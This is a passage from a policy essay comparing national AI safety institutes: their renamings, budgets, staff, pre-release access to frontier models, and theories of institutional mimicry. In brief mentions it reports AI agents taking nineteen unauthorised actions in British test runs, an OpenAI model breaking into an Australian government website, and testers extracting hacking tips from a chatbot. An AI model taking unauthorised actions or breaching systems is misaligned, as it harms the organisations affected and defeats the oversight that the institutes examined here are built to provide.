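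### Why the originals changed their names

Between February and December 2025, the British institute, the American institute and the Network all dropped the word "safety" from their names. The changes offer an unusual test of why other governments copy the model. If emulation drives the copying, new institutes should adopt whichever version carries the most prestige. A government that copies the model for its function has no reason to follow a new label and should keep whatever suits its own problem.

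Britain was the first to rename its institute. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, announced the new name, the AI Security Institute, at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the name would reflect the institute's focus on dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would not deal with bias or freedom of speech.

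Kyle insisted that the institute's work would stay the same. Ten days later he told Parliament that the new name better reflected the priorities its team had "always focused on", as Parallel Parliament's *Monday 24th February 2025* (2025) records. His account is only partly right, because it fits the institute's work better than its original aim. eWeek pointed out that the stated aim in 2023 was to explore every risk, from bias and misinformation to the loss of human control over AI. In practice, however, the institute's testers had concentrated on the gravest dangers from early on.

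The institute gained a team on criminal misuse, which works with the Home Office. In a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) said he had told the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any country, whether open or closed. He also kept its concern that models themselves could be dangerous, even without a malicious user. Work on bias would continue elsewhere in his department.

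Kyle's letter also gives a reason that sounds much more like Meyer and Rowan. The change, he wrote, "brings us into line with public expectations of an organisation like the Institute". If the institute had always worked on security, a better name would mainly change how outsiders saw it. The timing may also matter, because days earlier in Paris the American vice-president, JD Vance, had dismissed "hand-wringing about safety". Kyle didn't mention Vance, and the timing alone can't show that Britain was adjusting to the United States, but even the institute that others copied had to consider how it looked to a more powerful ally.

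**The United States** made the larger change. On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that its AI safety institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation, and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. This is an odd description of the institute, which had no regulatory power.

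The center stayed inside NIST and kept its voluntary agreements and its tests for cyber, biological and chemical dangers. Its new list of duties omits discrimination and watermarking, which were part of the 2023 plans. The list includes assessing foreign models for hidden back doors, measuring how the United States compares with its rivals, opposing "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad, and securing American dominance of AI standards.

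Observers interpreted the renaming in opposite ways. MacKenzie reported in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* that an advocacy group welcomed the continuation of the institute's core mission under a new name. Carvao (2025) saw the new name as a turn from managing long-term risks towards speed and global competitiveness. Both were partly right. An engineer who tested models for hacking ability could have carried on much as before, but the results now served a government that also wanted to win the global competition and discourage other countries from regulating.

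The Network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025. The UK government said the name reflected changing priorities and the need for evaluation science to keep up with the technology. The members then turned to common testing methods. All ten members stayed, including Kenya.

The old name also no longer fit the members. By that December, only Australia, Canada, Japan, Singapore and South Korea had, or had announced, a body called an AI safety institute. France's body had a different title, the EU had an office, Kenya had an envoy, and the two governments that began the trend had dropped the word "safety". A name that referred to the work suited all ten, and it let the Americans stay without defending a term their government disliked. This reason is inferred from the list of members and does not appear in the official announcement.

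### Did the copies follow?

The table puts the names in order. The last column gives the stated scope, which may differ from what the body does.

| Date | Body | Key words in the name | Stated scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | France | Evaluation, security | National security and public trust |
| February 2025 | Britain | Security, formerly safety | Weapons, cyberattacks and crime, but not bias |
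| June 2025 | United States | Standards, innovation; formerly safety | Security tests, foreign models and competition |
| November 2025 | Australia | Safety | Frontier risks and present harms |
| December 2025 | The Network | Measurement, evaluation, science; formerly safety institutes | Shared methods of testing |
| June 2026 | Germany | "AISI", in which the S can stand for either word | Security and safety first, opportunities later |
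| July 2026 | Malaysia | Safety for the institute, security for the new company's role | Testing, training, standards and compliance |

Australia is the clearest case of a copy keeping the original name. Its government chose "safety" nine months after Britain dropped the word and five months after the United States did. The broader word better describes the institute's mandate, which covers harms to vulnerable people today as well as frontier risks. Tim Ayres, the minister responsible, referred to the British body as a safety institute after it was renamed, which suggests he wasn't following its title closely.

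This is evidence against emulation of a leader, but weaker evidence against emulation of a norm. The Seoul texts had used the phrase "AI Safety Institutes", and Australian officials justified their institute by citing the commitments made at those summits. A government that wanted to be seen honouring the Seoul statement would have used Seoul's vocabulary even if it had no view on what safety meant. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources had also worked with the Network before Australia had an institute. In one exercise on AI agents, it relied on outside research groups for the technical work and described the Network's mission as advancing AI safety, so its officials may have chosen "safety" simply because they were used to the word.

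It is harder to tell whether Germany followed the renaming, because *Sicherheit* means both safety and security. English-language reports have translated *KI-Sicherheitsinstitut* both ways. But German advocates of an institute chose "security" when they used English. The Kira Center called for an "AI Security Institute" in March 2025, within weeks of the British announcement, and used the English words in a German article. Bitkom later did the same. Both groups evidently adopted Britain's new label, though they also wanted the features behind it.

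The German government acted out of concern about cyberattacks, which gave it a good practical reason to stress security. Copying Britain's title would have led to much the same name, so the name alone doesn't show whether Germany copied Britain. German ministries and agencies had more influence than the British remit on the decision to include both safety and security in the first phase and to leave room for a study of AI's opportunities.

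Malaysia used both words on the same day. It may have intended two separate jobs, with the institute testing models and the company protecting systems from attack, but their published duties overlap too much to be sure. It may also have wanted partners of either kind to recognise it. Both explanations fit the announcement, but a document that clearly divided the work would favour the first.

None of the three governments adopted the American title, although the United States is home to most of the leading developers and has the most to offer a partner. This is mild evidence that they were neither emulating the strongest state nor being coerced by it. The evidence is weaker than it seems because much of the American center's new purpose, such as securing American dominance of AI standards, was specific to the United States, and a country like Malaysia could hardly adopt it.

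Canada, Japan, Singapore and South Korea already had institutes when Britain and the United States dropped "safety" from the names of theirs, and all four kept the word. If these governments had founded their institutes mainly to resemble the British or American one, changing the name would have been an easy way to keep up the resemblance. But a new name also requires new signs, new contracts and explanations to parliament, and governments may have kept the old one out of habit. Foreign partners would have recognised the institutes under either name.

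France's government put *sécurité* into its institute's title two weeks before Kyle spoke in Munich, so it could not have been following Britain. French, like German, can use one word for both safety and security, and Singer and colleagues likewise translate the term in Chinese policy as "safety/security". The choice of word is therefore informative mainly where officials work in English, which leaves Australia and, less certainly, Malaysia.

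Three new institutes would prove little even without these difficulties. If each government had chosen between "safety" and "security" by tossing a coin, at least two of the three would have chosen "safety" half the time. Even all three would have done so one time in eight, which is too often to rule out chance. The choices also weren't independent, since officials read the same summit texts.

The institutes' mandates are better evidence of whether governments copied Britain than their names are. Britain explicitly excluded bias from its institute's mandate in February 2025, yet Australia and Malaysia later gave their institutes broader duties, and Germany has left the question open. No government is known to have narrowed its mandate because Britain did. This suggests that governments adapted the model to local aims rather than imitating Britain closely, though those aims could include pleasing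 several domestic groups as well as solving a technical problem.

A second American renaming will allow a cleaner test of emulation. In October 2026 the center in Washington became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Few governments would independently choose "super intelligence" for the name of a testing body, so if the phrase begins to appear in the titles of institutes whose work hasn't changed, that will be strong evidence of emulation. Officials' notes on why they chose or rejected the phrase would be better evidence than the titles.

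## What do the theories predict about the capacity of the copies, and how do the copies measure up?

An AI safety institute has capacity, in the sense used here, if it can test a leading model independently and have the result used. It falls short if its staff lack the skill or the computers for a hard test, have to rely on whatever the developer chooses to show them, or find a serious flaw that nobody fixes.

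The British institute is the natural standard for judging the copies. According to a New York Times report in The Indian Express, its testers have found major safety gaps in every leading model they have examined, and they recently took about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot. Xander Davies, who leads the team, said that developers "actually strengthen their system with us", but he was describing his own work, and developers don't have to act on it.

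The theories about why copies fall short come mostly from research on weak bureaucracies and on policy transfer between rich countries, so applying them to AI safety institutes is an extrapolation.

### Isomorphic mimicry

In *Looking Like a State* (2013), Lant Pritchett, Michael Woolcock and Matt Andrews asked why many governments stay bad at basic tasks such as policing after decades of reform and billions of dollars in aid. Part of their answer is isomorphic mimicry, in which a government adopts the outward form of a capable organisation without gaining its ability to perform. The term comes from biology, where a harmless snake can deter predators by looking like a venomous one.

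The mechanism has several steps:

1. The people who fund or judge an organisation can easily see its form, such as its legal mandate and its name, but they can't easily see how well it works.
2. They therefore reward form, with money or approval.
3. Managers gain more by adopting another recognised feature than by trying a risky way to do the job better.
4. The organisation survives without improving, and its respectable appearance hides the failure.

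A new institute with few engineers and no published tests has made a weak start, but it isn't a mimic if it is learning and someone will notice if it stops. Meyer and Rowan took no position on whether decoupling, the gap between an organisation's structure and its work, does harm. Pritchett and his colleagues think it does, because it removes the pressure to improve.

Their second explanation is premature load bearing, which means giving an organisation a task it is still too weak to handle. Its staff then look for ways to appear to comply, and the organisation can end up weaker than it began. Suppose a parliament required a new institute with nine engineers to approve every advanced model before release. The engineers couldn't test them all, so they would probably read the developers' own results and sign the form, giving the state's approval to claims that nobody had checked.

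*Building State Capability* (2017) recommends starting from a problem that people in the country recognise, trying small solutions and keeping what works. An institute that followed this advice might look quite unlike Britain's and still be good at its job.

### Three kinds of failed transfer

In 2000, Dolowitz and Marsh gave three reasons why a policy that works in one country may fail in another. The examples below apply them to AI safety institutes.

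- **Uninformed transfer** happens when officials know too little about how the original works. They might believe that Britain can demand models from developers, when it can only ask.
- **Incomplete transfer** leaves out whatever made the original succeed. A government might copy the lack of regulatory powers but not the expert staff whose help makes developers willing to cooperate.
- **Inappropriate transfer** ignores differences between the two countries. A voluntary system suits a government whose leaders can get the heads of AI companies into a room, as Rishi Sunak did in 2023. It may not suit one whose calls those companies don't return.

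Together, the theories predict that names and mandates will spread, because a government can adopt them in a single decision, but that skilled staff, computing power, developers' trust and the freedom to set salaries mostly will not.

### A sixteenth of the money

Money is the easiest to compare of the inputs that are hard to copy. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources told a minister in February 2026 that it had received A$29.8 million over four years for the country's institute, or A$7.45 million a year if spread evenly. Dudley-Nicholson reported that the British institute had A$120 million a year, about sixteen times as much.

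Averaging the funding evenly across the years overstates Australia's first year, when the institute received only A$3.5 million. That leaves an average of about A$8.8 million for each of the next three years, and from 2029–30 the department is to receive A$7.9 million a year. Tim Ayres, the industry minister, told senators that institutes like Australia's were "going to get stronger and better over time". Unless the government adds to these plans, Australia's institute would have to improve with slightly less money.

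Britain has about two and a half times as many people as Australia, so the gap per resident is closer to six to one. But testing a model is no cheaper for a small country, because an Australian team repeating a British test needs about the same number of engineers and the same computing time.

The British institute pays staff outside the senior ranks up to £145,000, or about A$264,000 if a pound is worth A$1.82. At that salary, the Australian institute's entire budget of A$7.45 million would pay for 28 people, with nothing left for computers. Britain's roughly 100 employees would cost £14.5 million at the same rate, less than a quarter of their institute's budget. Most of the British budget must therefore go on other things, presumably computing, grants and outside help, which a government that matched only the salaries would lack.

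The published figures for Britain look inconsistent, but they can be reconciled:

- **£66 million a year** appears in EIN Presswire's *AI experts cautiously optimistic about Government’s AI Safety Institute announcement* (2025), a press release from Australian campaigners for an institute. It equals A$120 million at the exchange rate used above, so the two are probably the same estimate in different currencies.
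- **£360 million** is the total government backing that the New York Times reported. The £100 million for the original taskforce plus four years at £66 million comes to £364 million. The total therefore probably includes money promised for future years, although no source consulted breaks it down.
- **£120 million** is new money that the government announced on 24 October 2026. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) calls it "additional" but does not say how many years it covers.

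In the same press release, an increase for another body, the AI Economics Institute, covers three years. If the £120 million covers three years too, the British institute will have about £106 million a year, and Australia's share will fall from a sixteenth to about a twenty-sixth. The government had an urgent reason to spend more. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported that two days before the announcement, governments and companies had shut down websites after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language.

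### What the institutes have and what they publish

The table covers the nine national institutes that had begun work by late 2026. "None found" means that the sources consulted don't mention any. Some may still exist, because governments often don't publish an institute's staff numbers and a developer may ask for a test to stay secret.

| Institute | Yearly budget | Staff | Published tests of advanced models | Access before release |
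|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | About £66m, before the 2026 increase | About 100 | Many, including Claude Mythos Preview | Yes, by agreement, but not to Mythos 5.1 |
| United States | About $10m | No figure found | Several, including a joint test of Llama 3.1 405B | Yes, by agreement |
| Canada | C$10m, of which half or more appears to go to outside researchers | No figure found | None of its own found | None found |
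| Australia | A$7.45m on average | No figure found | Joint exercises with the Network | Agreements with developers, but no test found |
| Japan | No figure found | About 30 in January 2025, including part-timers | Joint report with Singapore | None found |
| Singapore | No yearly figure; a S$50m grant from 2022 funds its host centre | No figure found | Joint test of Llama 3.1 405B, and tests in several languages | None found |
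| South Korea | No figure found | No figure found | Joint test of AI agents with Singapore | None found |
| France | No separate budget found | Four existing bodies contribute | None found under the institute's name | None found |
| Germany | No figure found | Two existing agencies form the core | Too early | None found |

The results fit the prediction fairly well. All nine governments have a body with a suitable title and a mandate to evaluate AI. Only the British and American institutes are known to have tested models before release, as was already the case when the Centre for Future Generations compared six bodies in September 2024. In two years, the number of institutes has grown much faster than the number with pre-release access.

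Most of the work published by institutes outside Britain and the United States consists of joint exercises. These are useful training, but they don't show what one institute could do alone, because a small team can contribute its knowledge of a language while a partner supplies the software and computers.

The American row doesn't fit the idea that developers gave access only to large, well-funded institutes. Britain's £66 million is about $88 million at the exchange rate in the New York Times report, nearly nine times the American institute's budget. If size and funding decided access, the American institute would have had little. The evidence on access, discussed below, suggests a better explanation.

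### Form and force in twenty jurisdictions

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo et al., 2026) is the most detailed study of how governments without frontier developers regulate advanced AI. Its sample includes Britain, the EU and most of the governments with institutes, but not the United States or China. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, the researchers searched laws, guidance, strategies and draft bills for four kinds of provisions on general-purpose AI: duties to assess large-scale risks, ways to evaluate models, prohibitions, and duties to report serious incidents. If a completed search found nothing, they recorded the absence as a result. Outside experts checked the findings for each jurisdiction.

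Schwab and colleagues conclude that governments "converge on form, but diverge on force". Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions had provisions of at least three kinds, but only 22% of all provisions were in binding law. The EU and Brazil together had more than half of the binding provisions, and ten jurisdictions had none.

The same pattern is more extreme for evaluation. The researchers found 136 provisions on evaluation, of which six were binding. Ninety provided for self-assessment, and thirty allowed assessment by an independent third party. Most of those that called for safety testing did not say what result would count as failure. Only two provisions in the whole sample mentioned human uplift testing, which measures how much a model adds to what a person could already do. It is one of the most direct ways to find out whether a chatbot would help someone make a weapon.

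Eleven of the jurisdictions had an evaluation body, but only one of these bodies, the EU AI Office, had the power to act on what it found.

The British institute has no enforcement powers either, so the other governments copied it faithfully on this point, and their institutes' lack of powers doesn't prove isomorphic mimicry. The danger is incomplete transfer. Britain can do without powers, to some extent, because developers want its testers' help and usually give them access. An institute that lacks both powers and the developers' cooperation cannot get a model before release or have a flaw fixed.

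Schwab and colleagues go further and call the problem outside the EU "a gap in authority rather than in capability". Their data can't rule out a gap in capability, because they recorded each body's legal powers but not its staff, budget or technical skill. Their eleven bodies include the German institute, which opened a month after the data closed, and the Indian one, which was looking for a director in May. The formal powers of these two look much like those of the institute in London.

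The study also left out companies' voluntary commitments and national security, the two areas where the British institute is strongest, so it probably understates what Britain can do. Legal form can mislead in other countries too. A Japanese expert told the researchers that companies take a ministry's guidance to mean "obey", although it isn't law.

A second comparison found a similar pattern. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) used public information to assess 24 countries' readiness for frontier AI on 22 indicators. Most were relatively well prepared in their institutions and organisation, but weaker in technical safety and in evaluation, verification and compliance. The writing group included staff of Beijing's own AI safety institute, who have a stake in the subject. The method may also exaggerate the contrast, because a government website is more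 likely to show a new office than a skilled team of testers.

### The input that governments can't copy

A government can raise an institute's budget and, with more effort, change its pay rules, but it can't grant the institute pre-deployment access on its own. Events in 2026 show that the developer may not have the final say over access either.

In April the British institute was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive Claude Mythos Preview for safety testing, according to the New York Times. Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Singapore and South Korea had each opened or announced an institute by then, but none of them received the model at first.

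In June, Anthropic extended access to Mythos to organisations in 15 more countries, as Information Age's *Anthropic gives Mythos AI to Australia's cyber defenders* reported. The countries reportedly included Italy, Spain, Belgium, Sweden and the Netherlands, none of which had an institute. Australia's signals intelligence agency welcomed the news, and the report does not mention the country's safety institute. Anthropic was giving organisations the model to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems, not to evaluate the model itself. Still, a government that had hoped an institute would bring it early access to Mythos would have seen neighbours get the model without one.

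Britain's position then weakened. In September Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, told a parliamentary committee that the institute had not received Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, but had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release and still had early access to some of the world's most capable models. Later that month Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the British institute until the American government had tested them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* quotes an American official as saying this had been "our policy with every new frontier model". Such a policy is hard to reconcile with Britain having tested Mythos within days of its announcement in April, unless the American government had tested it first.

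A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. It was not a legal order, but the companies had reason to take it seriously because earlier in the year the American government had stopped Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. According to Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to the institute.

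The White House soon reversed its request, so developers could again share models with Britain before release, according to an 11 October Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The Indian Express reported that Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, was asked about Britain's access that month and told reporters that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

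The episode shows that "trust" in the prediction cannot mean the trust of developers alone. De Zoete credited the institute's access to its "trusted relationships" with developers, which had probably taken years of good work to build, but these were not enough when the developers' own government objected. An institute elsewhere could therefore hire excellent testers, win over every company in California and still lose access because of a decision in Washington.

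This also explains why the American institute is an exception. It doesn't need to be large to get access, because the companies have strong reasons to cooperate with the government that regulates and protects them. In June 2026 President Donald Trump signed an order asking American developers to share their most powerful models with the government for cybersecurity tests, up to 30 days before wider release. No other government can copy that position, except perhaps China's with its own developers.

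Other governments could use the law instead. Schwab and colleagues found two binding provisions that require developers to evaluate their models, one in the EU's AI Act and the other in South Korea's framework law on AI. However, they write in their summary that no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes such a duty, so the Korean case must be open to interpretation. Australia now plans to make companies allow independent evaluation as a condition of operating there. Developers could respond by delaying a release in Australia or leaving a small market, and it isn't clear that a law could apply to a model not yet offered there.

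### Could a small institute be good enough?

It may be unfair to judge every institute by whether it could do what Britain's does. Few countries need a second team to repeat the Mythos test. Most may gain more from a small team that works on something the British institute neglects, such as safeguards in several languages, which Singapore tests. Much of this work needs no special access, because a team can test a model in Hindi or Malay as soon as it is released. The results come too late to prevent a bad release, but they can still lead to a fix. The British institute's first published results covered only models that were already public.

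Specialising is also close to what Andrews, Pritchett and Woolcock recommend, since it starts from a local problem. But a specialised institute has to rely on others for everything outside its field, and the September dispute showed how quickly a foreign partner can lose the ability to help.

A government can also borrow capacity by using Inspect, the free British software, or by hiring private testers. Schwab and colleagues report that the EU AI Office has engaged METR, an American evaluator of frontier models, to support its methods for assessing the risk that people lose control of an AI system. METR and Apollo Research, another private tester, have also tested models before release under voluntary agreements with developers. Most government institutes appear to lack this kind of access, which suggests that skill matters more than official status in getting it. But private testers say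 that their access is inconsistent and that they get days with a model rather than weeks.

A government that hires outsiders still needs its own experts to choose the right test, notice when a contractor has done it badly and explain the result to a minister. That might take five good people instead of a hundred, and a budget like Australia's could cover five.

The hardest reply to assess is that the copies need more time, but age alone doesn't explain why institutes that opened in 2024 have published so little of their own. Britain published results within seven months of founding its institute and had hired leading researchers well before that. Still, three of the eight copies opened only in 2025 or 2026, and Canada's is growing. A Canadian expert told Schwab and colleagues that the country's National Research Council had recently advertised for staff to evaluate frontier models.

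Even a large budget and experienced staff don't guarantee competence. According to Schwab and colleagues, the British institute disclosed a failure in July 2026 in which it counted nineteen unauthorised actions by AI agents across ten test runs. A smaller institute that copied the British tests without better safeguards might have the same accident, with fewer staff to notice it.

### Which predictions hold?

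The prediction about names and mandates holds, and Canada's later change of name strengthens it. Canada's institute kept the word "safety" when Britain and the United States dropped it in 2025. Schwab and colleagues note that it has since become the Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science institute, which repeats almost exactly the words the Network chose for itself in December 2025. An outsider can learn from the new name which group the institute belongs to, but not what it can test.

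The public evidence also supports the prediction that money and developers' trust would not transfer to the copies. Freedom to set pay has spread little. Australia's institute hires under ordinary public service rules, and Germany's is still waiting for a decision. The prediction is plausible for skilled staff and computing power, but it is untested in most countries because governments publish so few figures.

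Two predictions fit the evidence poorly. Decoupling implies that a weak institute would hide its weaknesses, but Japan's institute published its staff numbers and complained openly about its shortage of specialists. Australian senators publicly questioned the minister about the budget, which anyone can look up. People in both countries could therefore judge their institute on more than its form, which makes mimicry harder to sustain. There is also little sign of uninformed transfer. The British institute's design was public from the start, and most governments seem to have understood that its access was voluntary.

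Isomorphic mimicry can't be tested yet, because it is a claim about organisations that stay weak for years. If an institute has published no frontier test of its own by 2030 but still has its budget and seat in the Network, it would be a strong example of mimicry. If its government had cut the funding or replaced the leadership because of the poor results, the theory would fit less well, even though the institute had failed.

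Australia will be the first real test of premature load bearing. Under the plan of November 2026, its institute would give a new regulator technical expertise and oversight as global standards evolve, according to Piper Alderman. This would add to the work its four teams already do. As far as the published accounts show, the government has announced no extra money for the added work.

One recent failure suggests how much the institute's contacts with developers still have to improve. *Australia to adopt 'mandatory' AI safeguards* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that an OpenAI model broke into an Australian government website in June 2026, and that the company didn't tell the government until September, when it wrote to a general email address that officials check once a day. The institute says it has agreements with frontier developers, though it isn't public whether OpenAI had signed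 one by then. A working relationship should at least have given the company a direct contact.

If the regulator begins work in 2027 or 2028 and the institute still has about A$8 million a year, its staff may have to accept the developers' own test results. In that case, the theory's prediction would be correct. If the law brings models, money and engineers at the same time, the extra work could strengthen the institute instead.
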